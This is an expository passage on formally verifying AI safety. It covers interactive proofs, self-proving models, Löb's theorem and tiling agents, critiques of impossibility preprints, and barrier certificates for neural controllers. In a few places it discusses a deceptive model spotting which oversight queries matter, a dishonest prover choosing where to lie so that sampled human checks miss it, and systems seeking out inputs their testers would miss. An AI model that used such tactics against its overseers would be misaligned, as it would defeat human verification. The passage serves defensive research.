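s(r) ≤ s(r − 1) + (r − 1) × N/p

Adding these up gives less than N³/p. The protocol for matrices of zeros and ones uses a prime between N! and 2 × N!, so the risk is below one in 3,600 for a 10 × 10 matrix and about 3 in 10¹⁵ for a 20 × 20 one. The induction shows that a false claim almost certainly leads to another false claim, until the verifier reaches a 1 × 1 matrix and can see the error. This holds even if the prover is dishonest. Adi Shamir soon extended the technique to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

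### Models that prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a trained model as the prover. A Self-Proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove it to a verifier that a person has written and analysed. Soundness covers every input and every possible prover, so it holds even if the model's training has gone badly wrong. The model's ability to prove its answers is guaranteed only on average. If it convinces the verifier on a fraction β of inputs from some distribution, and the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability at most s, then the model is right on at least β − s of those inputs.

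The method was tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, the model supplies the multipliers −1 and 1. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The same reasoning holds for any two numbers, so a wrong answer cannot pass the check.

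Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When it learned only to answer, it was right 99.8% of the time. When it also learned from examples of accepted proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved its answer only 60.3% of the time. Further training that rewarded it when the verifier accepted its proof raised the share of proved answers to 78.3%. Another version learned from proofs that included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method. It was right 98.6% of the time and proved its answer 96.0% of the time, so on about 2.6% of inputs it gave a right answer that it couldn't prove.

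Users don't have to trust this model, but someone has to write a sound verifier for each function, and current training methods also require a separate model for each function. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train large language models, as an implementation of their reward method. In practice, those rewards often come from an answer key or software tests. A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, so tests don't preserve the guarantee against every prover.

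### Verifiers that are also learned

Nobody knows how to write a sound verifier for many of the tasks people give to language models. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train the verifier as well. In their game, the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then tries to get every claim accepted. They show that a valid interactive proof corresponds to an approximate equilibrium of this game if the verifier minimises its worst-case error. Learning has to approximate that worst case from a finite set of labelled examples.

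Their harder experiment asked whether a Python program met a description in ordinary English. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and the researchers fine-tuned both over eight rounds. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best protocols made the verifier around 11% more accurate than one trained alone. They also reduced the share of cases that the verifier got wrong on all ten attempts, which is closer to what soundness requires. But ten attempts against one trained prover are weak evidence of how the verifier would perform against a prover with another strategy, and GPT-4o-mini had inserted the bugs itself. Hammond and Adam-Day say the method should not "be understood as guaranteeing safety" in its current form.

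The same difficulty arises in two papers from 2026. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), language models act as prover and verifier without further training. If a false claim gets past the verifier with probability q in each round, it survives T independent rounds with probability q^T. With q at one half, ten rounds would reduce the risk to about one in a thousand. The paper doesn't claim this guarantee for its own system, because a model near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones. It examines only whether the exchange separates reliable from unreliable answers in practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees for a human verifier assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds. If a verifier that misses a flaw once will miss it every time, the risk after ten rounds is still one half.

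*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) has a narrower aim. It uses interactive proofs to establish statistical claims about a model, such as how well it scores, and allows for the owner and the verifier getting different results on the same input. A verified score is useful, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is right.

### Does "is this action safe?" have the right structure?

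The permanent is checkable because its values at different inputs determine one another. The question "is this action safe?" mostly lacks this structure. A plan can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, two harmless changes to a program can combine to open a security hole. No one knows how to replace a question about one plan with questions about random plans whose answers would settle it. Without such a method, an overseer has to show the model the real plan. A deceptive model might then recognise that the question matters, which a program that sees only random matrices can't do.

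The model may not behave like a fixed program either. Fresh copies with no shared memory behave more like one than a single long conversation does, but their answers can still vary randomly.

The structure that a checker relies on needn't be algebraic. Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues (2007), in *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking*, built checkers for a wide class of problems characterised only by how hard they are to compute. So the lack of a neat polynomial doesn't prove that a checker for safety is impossible. But every function in that class has an exact definition, which "safe" usually lacks.

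A natural response is to let people supply the missing definition. The verifier could treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that it can consult but not look inside, and try to consult it as rarely as possible. Standard interactive proofs don't allow for this, because they need a mathematical description of the whole computation. One remedy is debate, which adds a rival prover. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for methods that need only one prover. They cite a proof that no such method works for every computation. If the result depends on many unpredictable answers from the oracle, and one wrong answer can change the result, the verifier has to check them all.

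They find two cases that work. In one, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, like the permanent of a small matrix, and a single query is enough. Human judgement has no known formula of that kind. In the other, the computation is robust: its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then check a random sample of those answers. If a result could be wrong only when more than 5% of the judgements behind it were wrong, about 135 random checks would catch a false result with 99.9% probability, however many judgements there were.

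Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every single judgement wouldn't mean much. That seems right for the overall quality of a long report, but wrong for many safety questions, where a single malicious line in 10,000 makes the program unsafe. A reviewer who checked 135 random lines would have about a 1.4% chance of finding that line.

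They also suggest making a task more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces careless mistakes, but it doesn't stop a dishonest prover that can choose where to lie. Suppose five people judge each of the 10,000 lines. The prover needs to misreport only three of the 50,000 answers to reverse the majority on the bad line, and a random sample would have to include most of the answers to find those three reliably.

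Some parts of a safety question can be defined exactly, such as whether a program can ever write to files outside its own folder. Model checkers answer such questions about formally described systems, and *iSMC* (2026) presents one that certifies its results through an interactive proof. The user still has to decide whether staying inside the folder is enough to make the program safe.

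## What do the limits of logic and computation rule out?

A consistent system of reasoning can't prove that everything it proves is true, and no program can correctly judge the safety of every other program. Both are theorems, so more capable AI won't overturn them, but neither rules out proving that a particular system is safe. Four preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 2025 and 2026 claim much stronger limits on verifying AI, but their proofs support narrower conclusions than their abstracts suggest.

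### Why a theory can't prove its own soundness

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, stated so precisely that a program can check any proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is an example. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and sound if everything it proves is true. Numbers can encode proofs, so a theory of arithmetic can express facts about its own proofs. We write T ⊢ φ when a theory T proves the statement φ, and □φ for the arithmetical statement "T proves φ".

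In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. In symbols, if T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□(0 = 1), where □ means "provable in T".

The proof uses a sentence G that is true exactly when T doesn't prove G. If T proved G, T would also prove that G is provable in T, because checking a proof is simple arithmetic. T would then prove that G is false, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G. T can formalize this argument, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent T can't do.

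One might hope for something weaker. Perhaps T could prove, of each statement φ, that if T proves φ then φ is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this only for statements it proves anyway:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. T can prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if T already proves the conjecture.

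Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with ¬φ as an extra axiom. T′ proves ¬φ, so it also proves that T doesn't prove φ. If T′ were inconsistent, T would prove φ, so T′ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T′ is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

A theory that proved □φ → φ for every φ would thus prove every statement, including 0 = 1. Even without these theorems, a theory's proof of its own soundness would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own soundness.

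### Agents that build their successors

The 2013 draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, applies Löb's theorem to AI systems that build other AI systems. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents highly similar to itself, with similar goals, which then do the same. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on tiling agents, such an agent trusts a later one if it can prove that whatever the later agent concludes will be true.

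Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It is considering building a second agent that follows the same rule with the same T. The first agent can't check the second agent's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know what situations the second agent will face. It has to reason in general terms that the second agent will act only if T proves the action is safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that the second agent's actions will therefore be safe.

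Löb's theorem rules out the middle premise. If T proved "if T proves that action b is safe, then b is safe" for every action b, T would prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. This problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, prevents the first agent from approving the second, even though nothing is wrong with the second agent and the two reason identically.

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can prove that T₂ is sound, so it can approve a successor that uses T₂. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The chain stops there because T₀ can't prove its own soundness.

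Starting at T₁₀₀ allows a hundred successors. Even a theory that contains all of the Tₙ allows only finitely many, because the first successor must use some particular Tₙ, and only n more can follow. The logical strength also falls with every generation, whereas developers want each generation to be more capable than the one before.

### Safety for a limited number of steps

*Vingean Reflection* (Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, 2015) reviews attempts to get round the obstacle. The title refers to the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can predict in detail what a much smarter mind will do. An agent that could predict each of its successor's actions would already be as capable as the successor, so an agent has to approve a more capable successor on general grounds.

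One construction from this line of research lets every generation use the same theory. It adds to arithmetic a symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms don't specify. It also adds the principle that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1.

Each agent now acts only if it can prove that no accident will follow within κ steps. Suppose Agent 1 is deciding whether to build Agent 2, which has the same theory and the same rule. If κ is 0, there are no steps to check. If κ is greater than 0, Agent 2 will act only on a proof that no accident follows within κ steps, and the new principle lets Agent 1 conclude that none follows within κ − 1. Agent 1 can check the present step directly, which covers all κ steps, so it can approve Agent 2. Agent 2 can approve Agent 3 in the same way.

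People can show by ordinary induction on κ that this theory is sound whatever κ is. When κ is 0, the new principle has no effect. When κ is n + 1, the principle asserts only that everything the theory proves is true when κ is n, so if the theory is sound for n, it is also sound for n + 1. The agents can't use this argument to establish that their own theory is sound. By Löb's theorem, they can't even prove that κ is greater than 0.

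Under this construction, Agent 1 can show that its successor, Agent 2, will cause no accident for κ steps, but not that it will achieve a goal such as delivering a parcel by Friday. To show that, Agent 1 would need to know that what Agent 2 proves about Friday is true, and the principle guarantees this only if κ is greater than 0.

Unrestricted trust would have a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. An agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. It trusts its successor to ensure this, so it doesn't press the button itself. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

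Fallenstein and Soares studied proof-based agents because these were the best formal model they had of an agent reasoning about a smarter successor. They didn't claim that real AI systems would act only on formal proofs.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Logical induction replaces proof with probability. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it learns more theorems. By definition, no efficiently computable strategy for betting against these probabilities can win unlimited amounts while risking only a limited sum.

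*Logical Induction* (2016) proves that such an algorithm doesn't expect its opinions to move in a predictable direction. For a quantity X, in the long run,

today's expectation of X ≈ today's expectation of the later expectation of X

If a logical inductor expects its estimate of X to be high tomorrow, its estimate is already high today. It also has a form of self-trust. Conditional on its later probability for a statement being above 90%, its current probability for that statement is roughly 90% or more.

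The theorem can't guarantee this exactly, because a sentence can refer to the algorithm's own probabilities. Let L be the sentence "on day 100, the algorithm's probability for L will be below 50%". Suppose that on day 100 the probability is 50% or more. Then L is false, so its probability given that supposition should be zero, but exact self-trust would require it to be at least 50%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) confirms that logical inductors lack the exact property, and gives a version in which the algorithm has only limited-precision access to its later probabilities. If the later probability for L is extremely close to 50%, the algorithm can't tell which side of 50% it is on, and the contradiction disappears.

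Besides giving up certainty and exactness, this approach provides no useful deadline for its guarantees. They hold in the limit, and an overseer who has to approve a model this month can't tell how close the limit is. Self-trust of this kind also concerns beliefs, whereas an agent that builds a successor has to trust the successor's choices. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) address that problem in *Understanding Trust*. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but add that he gave no positive result. They sketch some basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility.

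### Milawa's eleven levels

A program can nevertheless help verify a more capable version of itself. Jared Davis did this with Milawa, a theorem prover he built for his 2009 dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*. Proofs about programs are often too long for people to read, so people check them with software, and the more sophisticated that software is, the harder it is to know it is correct.

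Milawa has eleven proof checkers. Level 1 accepts only the most primitive steps of reasoning, and it is simple enough that mathematicians can read it and convince themselves that it is sound. Each higher level accepts some steps that the levels below don't, so its proofs can be shorter. For example, a higher level might accept a single step from "A implies B", "B implies C" and "C implies D" to "A implies D", where Level 1 would need two steps. Level 11 resembles a simplified version of ACL2, an established theorem prover.

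Davis needed to prove that each level is faithful to Level 1, meaning that whenever Level n accepts a proof of φ, a Level 1 proof of φ exists. He first used Level 11 to find proofs of fidelity for all the levels, without assuming that Level 11 was right. A program then translated each proof into one that the level below could check. This gave a Level 1 proof that Level 2 is faithful, a Level 2 proof that Level 3 is faithful, and so on up to a Level 10 proof that Level 11 is faithful. Going one level at a time kept the proofs to a manageable size.

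This argument is an induction whose base case is Level 1, which people have read. For the inductive step, suppose that Level 4 is faithful. It accepts a proof that Level 5 is faithful, so a Level 1 proof of the same fact exists. Level 1 is sound, so Level 5 is faithful. Level 11 did most of the proof search, but the argument doesn't depend on Level 11 being right.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because fidelity is a weaker claim than soundness. Writing □₁ and □₁₁ for provability at Levels 1 and 11, Milawa proves

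□₁₁φ → □₁φ

Level 1 doesn't prove □₁φ → φ, which would be a proof of its own soundness. People who have read Level 1 take the step from "Level 1 proves φ" to φ themselves. A tiling agent has nobody outside it to take that step, so Milawa's method alone wouldn't let the agent act on what its successor proves.

Magnus Myreen and Davis later replaced the human reading with a machine-checked proof. *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (2014) uses another prover, HOL4, to show that everything Milawa proves is true, and extends the proof down to the machine code that runs Milawa. HOL4 can do this because its logic is stronger than Milawa's. The trusted base now includes HOL4 and the mathematical model of the processor.

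Fidelity also means that Level 11 can't prove anything that Level 1 couldn't prove in principle. It is only better at finding proofs and writing them briefly. Many gains in AI capability might be similar, if an old checker could still confirm the new system's answers. But that requires expanding the new system's reasoning into steps that the old checker accepts, and nobody knows how to do that for a model's opinion that a large codebase contains no hidden sabotage.

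### Rice's theorem

Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern what a theory can prove about itself. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no program can decide correctly, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever output the command "delete". For any program M, we can build a new one that runs M, ignores its output, and then outputs "delete". The new program outputs "delete" exactly when M stops, so a checker that always worked could tell us whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every case.

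Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure that always gives an answer and is always right. It still allows a checker that sometimes rejects safe programs. For example, a checker could reject every program whose code contains a "delete" instruction, even in a part that never runs, along with any program able to produce the command in some other way. It would be fast and would never pass an unsafe program, but it would reject many harmless ones. The theorem also allows proofs about individual programs, such as the proof that the counter x is always even. And it covers only what programs compute, so a checker can decide many questions about how their code is written.

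### Is a finite system too large to check?

Rice's theorem applies to programs that can take inputs of any length. If a neural network takes inputs of a fixed size, a tester could in principle try all of them, but that might take far too long. In the preprint *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that this makes advanced AI practically impossible to verify.

Yao's central theorem is that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, a single counterexample is enough to confirm quickly that the answer is "no", and the coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A fast general method for any of them would show that P = NP. Yao assumes a system flexible enough to compute any yes-or-no function of m input bits. For any logical formula with m variables, such a system can implement a policy that acts safely exactly when the formula is true. The policy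 is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations of values, and deciding that is known to be coNP-complete.

This proof is standard, and it rules out a fast method that works for every such policy, unless P = NP. It doesn't show that any particular policy is hard to verify. The proof covers only tolerances below 1 in 2ᵐ, which shrink as the system grows, although Yao says the difficulty extends to error rates people would tolerate in practice, such as one in a billion. One in a billion is below that limit only if m is 29 or less, and a computer can then try every input, since there are at most 537 million. For larger systems, about three billion random tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, however many inputs there are.

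Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable system, or one that deceives its testers, might seek out the rare inputs that random tests miss. That is a good reason to want more than a low average error rate, but it doesn't make every system hard to verify. Großmann (2026), who is sympathetic to Yao's conclusion, cites Yao's result among others in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, also a preprint. These include a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete. Yet Großmann grants that such worst-case results "do not imply that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify". On this view, they count against a general procedure for certifying AI in open-ended use, but engineers may still be able to build systems that are easier to verify.

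Yao also claims that safe settings of a network's parameters occupy zero volume among all possible settings, so training will almost never find one. The proof doesn't work, because Yao states in it that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters. If so, any network whose margin is above the required minimum stays above it under every small enough change, and therefore lies inside a region of safe settings with positive volume. In a simulation that Yao offers as support, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold, so safe policies were rare but not vanishingly rare.

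The preprint opens by arguing that machine-learning safety is circular. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules, but they would need to know all the rules to produce training examples that cover them. But people can often recognise a violation without being able to list every possible violation in advance. They can therefore supply examples without a complete list, which leaves the question of how well the system generalises from them.

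### Is some safe behaviour too complex to certify?

In another preprint, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour above a certain level of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of nearly a million bits, because they have no pattern that would allow a much shorter program.

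In Hasan's set-up, x records a system's input, its output and the policy that the output should follow, and P(x) is the statement that the output complies. The verifier is a theory T that is sound and whose proofs a program can list one by one. Hasan proves that once n is large enough, T can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose T could prove such a statement for n = 1 billion. A program could then search through T's proofs, stop at the first one of this form and output its x. The program needs only a fixed set of instructions for the search and about 30 bits to store n, so it would be far shorter than a billion bits. But it outputs x, so K(x) would be less than a billion, and T would have proved something false.

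The argument is correct, but the obstacle lies entirely in the second half of the statement, the claim that x is complex. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a theory can't prove that particular strings have very high complexity. T may still be able to prove P(x). Suppose the policy is that a number must be even, and x is an even number with a million random binary digits. If a million exceeds T's limit, T can't prove that x is complex, but it can easily prove from the last digit that x is even.

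Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. The even numbers are a counterexample, because a fixed program can check whether any number is even, however complex the number is. The theorem shows that a fixed verifier can't certify complexity, but it doesn't establish whether the verifier can certify safety. The proposed remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each output and have a checker verify it. This design is sensible, but a fixed program that checks proofs in T is a verifier by Hasan's definition, so attaching a proof wouldn't help if the theorem did rule out certifying these cases.

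### Must the regress of verifiers go on for ever?

The claim most relevant to induction comes from a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026). It argues that no algorithm can tell whether a safe system will still be safe after it modifies itself, and that adding more AI supervisors only moves the problem up a level.

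The preprint represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program into its successor. A step "preserves" a property P if the program and its successor both have P or both lack it. The theorem assumes that what the successor computes depends only on what the current program computes, not on how it is written. It also assumes that Φ turns at least one program with P into one without it, and that any program that never gives an answer lacks P, as does its successor. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the step preserves P. Preservation is a property of what a program computes, so the result is another instance of Rice's theorem.

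Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even if we know the present program has P, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will have it. The preprint's own example shows this doesn't follow. In it, P is the property of giving an answer for every input, and Φ replaces each program with one that answers only when the input is 0. The successor never has P, so an algorithm that always replies "no" is always right. The undecidable question in this example is whether the present program has P, which the induction hypothesis takes as given.

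Some rules for self-modification make the safety of the next version undecidable. If each new version begins by running an arbitrary program that the old version chose, the new version's safety may depend on whether that program ever stops. So no general procedure can judge every possible self-modification. A developer can still restrict the system to changes that a checker can handle, or reject any change that comes without a proof.

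Gumbau Mezquita starts from the idea that a supervisor has to be as general as the AI it supervises, and infers that it will be another self-modifying AI, whose future reliability is undecidable in the same way. Its own supervisor will have the same problem, so no finite tower of supervisors can give a guarantee. But the theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself under a rule that can destroy its good behaviour. Level 1 of Milawa does not modify itself. It is a short, fixed program, yet it can check proofs about programs far more complicated than itself.

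The preprint's case against simpler supervisors is that any verifier that finishes can inspect only finitely many inputs, so an unsafe system can behave well on those and badly on the rest. This is true of verifiers that rely on testing. The preprint proves that if a verifier checks only behaviour on finite sets of inputs fixed in advance, and passes any system that behaves correctly on them, then some sequence of systems will be unsafe at every stage and still pass. A verifier that reads a proof, such as the one about the counter, isn't limited in this way.

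Gumbau Mezquita adds that none of this shows that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and accepts that checking one fixed, finite system is decidable, though it may take impossibly long. Giving up either completeness or speed removes the contradiction, and a verifier that sometimes rejects safe systems gives up only completeness.

### A gate for self-modification

Scrivens (2026), in the preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, each of which a gate accepts or rejects. The preprint contains both an impossibility theorem and a way around it. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and aₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that the overall risk stays bounded, and the sum of the aₙ to be infinite,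 so that the system never stops improving.

The impossibility theorem is about gates that look at some features of a change and classify it as safe or unsafe. It assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap on those features, so that any set of feature values that some safe changes have is also one that some unsafe changes have. With a further limit on how different the two groups can be, this gives

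aₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

where C and β are constants and β is less than 1. Suppose δₙ is 1/n² and β is 3/4. Then aₙ is at most C/n^1.5, and these chances add up to a finite number over infinitely many steps. A gate that becomes strict enough to keep the risk bounded will eventually reject almost every improvement. The result covers risks that shrink at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, and Scrivens admits that it can fail for risks that shrink more slowly.

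The effect is large even over a finite number of steps. Scrivens works out the case where the features follow normal distributions with means one standard deviation apart and the δₙ may add up to at most 1. The best possible classifier then accepts about 9% of safe changes over 100 steps, and about 0.0087% over a million steps. These figures make the N × ε problem for induction over many training steps more precise, because they show how many safe changes a classifier must reject to keep ε very small.

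A gate can avoid this limit by starting from a system that someone has already verified. Suppose a robot's planned path stays at least 2 metres from every obstacle, and each unit of change in the robot's parameters shifts the path by at most 4 metres. Any change smaller than 0.5 then shifts the path by less than 2 metres and can't cause a collision. The gate accepts only changes that keep the parameters less than 0.5 from their verified values, so it never accepts an unsafe change.

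Scrivens presents this as a fundamental difference between classifying and verifying. But the ball gate also sorts changes into two groups, and the inequality is supposed to apply to every rule that does so. It doesn't apply here because the ball contains safe changes and no unsafe ones, which makes the overlap assumption false. For the same reason, the theorem wouldn't apply to a classifier that used distance from the verified parameters as a feature. The theorem therefore rules out gates that rely on features where safe and unsafe changes always overlap, but not a proof about a particular change.

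Scrivens tested the ball gate on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, allowing changes to 147,456 added parameters. "Safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes tested inside the ball were safe. Fifty successes alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, so the claim of zero errors depends on a bound on how quickly perplexity can change. For GPT-2, Scrivens estimated that bound from 100 random probes and multiplied the estimate by five, which doesn't prove that the bound holds. For models with at most 17,408 adjustable parameters, the preprint reports mathematically derived bounds.

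The gate was also very cautious, since 92 of the 100 changes tested outside the ball were safe. It always measures distance from the original parameters, so it can accept changes forever while the system stays inside the same small ball. To let the system move further, someone has to verify a new centre and work out how far the system can safely move from it.

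## Can a separate checker prove that a learned controller stays safe?

A separate program can prove that a small neural network will keep a machine within safe limits for ever. The program works from the network's weights and an equation for how the machine moves, so anyone who accepts the result has to trust the program and the equation, but not the network. Researchers have done this for a simple car, a cart balancing a pole and, in part, a quadrotor. The proofs get much harder as machines get more complicated, and nobody has such an equation for an AI system that deals with people.

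### Barrier certificates

A controller is the part of a machine that reads its current state, such as its position and speed, and chooses what to do next. To prove that a controller is safe, we can look for a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state a number and meets three conditions. B must be zero or less at every starting state and above zero at every unsafe state. If B is zero or less at one step, it must also be zero or less at the next. The condition on starting states is the base case of a proof by induction, and the condition on successive steps is the inductive step. Together they show that B stays at zero or less as the machine runs, so the machine never reaches an unsafe state.

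Suppose a cart moves along a short track, and x is its distance in metres to the right of the centre. It starts within 0.5 metres of the centre and falls off if it goes more than 1 metre either way. A network with two units calculates u, the controller's contribution to the cart's next position:

next x = 0.5x + u(x)

u(x) = 0.3 × relu(x) − 0.3 × relu(−x)

Here relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Many neural networks consist largely of units like this.

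We need to know where the cart can go next from anywhere on the track. If x is between −1 and 1, each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so u is between −0.3 and 0.3. The other term, 0.5x, is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the next x is between −0.8 and 0.8. This method, called interval arithmetic, replaces each number with a range, so one calculation covers infinitely many states.

Now take B(x) = x² − 1 and check the three conditions:

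- At the start, x is within 0.5, so B(x) is at most 0.25 − 1 = −0.75.
- In the unsafe region, x² is greater than 1, so B(x) is above zero.
- If B(x) is zero or less, x is within 1. The next x is then within 0.8, so B is at most 0.64 − 1 = −0.36.

All three hold, so the cart never falls off. This network is easy to simplify, since its two units add up to 0.3x, which makes the next position 0.8x. But the proof didn't use that fact, and the same method can work on networks that nobody can simplify.

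Real machines usually move continuously, so they have no "next step". The third condition instead requires B to be falling wherever it equals zero, which stops the machine from crossing from the safe side to the unsafe side.

### When ranges are too loose

Interval arithmetic can fail even when a system is safe. Suppose the cart would drift outwards by itself and the network pushes it back:

next x = 1.2x − 0.5 × relu(x) + 0.5 × relu(−x)

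The next x is 0.7x, which is safe. But interval arithmetic doesn't account for the network always pushing against the drift, so it adds the largest possible drift, 1.2, to the largest possible push, 0.5, and gives a limit of 1.7.

We can keep that information by bounding each unit with a straight line. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) is never below x, and relu(−x) is never above 0.5 − 0.5x. Substituting these lines gives

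next x ≤ 1.2x − 0.5x + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5x) = 0.45x + 0.25

which is at most 0.7 on this track. The same reasoning from below gives −0.7, so the cart is safe.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verification program does this for much larger networks. The program first quickly searches for a state that breaks the condition. If it finds none, it works backwards through the network one layer at a time, replacing each unit with straight lines above and below it. If the resulting bound is too loose, it divides the range of states into smaller boxes and tries again on each, because straight lines fit a curve better over a short distance. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

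The checker reports that the condition holds, gives a state where it fails, or returns "unknown" when time runs out. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, because the checker may return "unknown". Neither "unknown" nor a failure to find a certificate means that the controller is unsafe.

### Looking back more than one step

In k-induction, we assume a property holds at k consecutive stages, instead of just one, and prove it for the next stage. The base case has to cover the first k stages. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) traces the method to hardware and software verification.

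Suppose each reading in a sequence is half the reading two steps earlier, and the first two readings are between −0.5 and 0.5. We want to prove that every reading is between −1 and 1. Ordinary induction on this condition fails because the next reading depends on the previous one, not the present one. In k-induction with k = 2, we assume that two successive readings are between −1 and 1. The next reading is half the earlier of the two, so it is between −0.5 and 0.5. The first two readings also meet the condition, so every reading does. Ordinary induction would need a condition that covers two successive readings. That condition is easy to find here, but in a complicated system k-induction may work with a much simpler certificate than ordinary induction needs.

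*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to barrier certificates. It lets B rise by up to ε in one step, as long as B is no higher after k steps than it was before them. B starts at zero or less, so it can never rise above (k − 1) × ε, and all unsafe states must have values above that. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, for example, B can rise from 0 to 0.1 but must return to 0 or less on the next step. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses k-inductive certificates for neural network controllers that receive noisy readings of the state.

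### Finding a certificate without trusting whoever found it

Counterexample-guided synthesis searches for B automatically. A learner trains a second network to meet the conditions on a sample of states. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, then looks for any state that breaks a condition. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and retrains the network. This repeats until the solver proves that no such state exists or someone stops the process.

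For the first cart, the learner might begin with x² − 0.2. The solver could return x = 0.5, a starting state where this function is 0.05 but must be zero or less. After retraining, the learner might produce x² − 0.5, which meets all three conditions.

Only the solver has to be trusted. It checks every candidate certificate over all the states, so even a malicious learner could at worst fail to produce a valid one. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive, but reports that it works on many different problems.

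The solver must also be correct. Many fast verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and a bound rounded in the wrong direction could make the verifier accept a false certificate.

Wooding and colleagues tested the whole procedure on a system with two state variables. They treated its exact equations as unknown, but started with a list of six terms that might appear in them. One short run was enough to work out the equations. They then trained a certificate network with four hidden units on 1,000 states. The solver, dReal, found a violation, so they added 20 points near it and retrained. This time dReal found no counterexample for k = 2, although the same function failed the ordinary test with k = 1.

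This result has a gap because the theorem assumes that the system never leaves the square the solver searched, where both variables are between −2 and 2. Under the published equations, a system that starts at (0.5, −2), one of the permitted starting states, leaves the square after about three seconds, and the proof covers it only until then. In their discrete-time stability proofs, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by having the verifier also check that the next state stays inside the region being searched.

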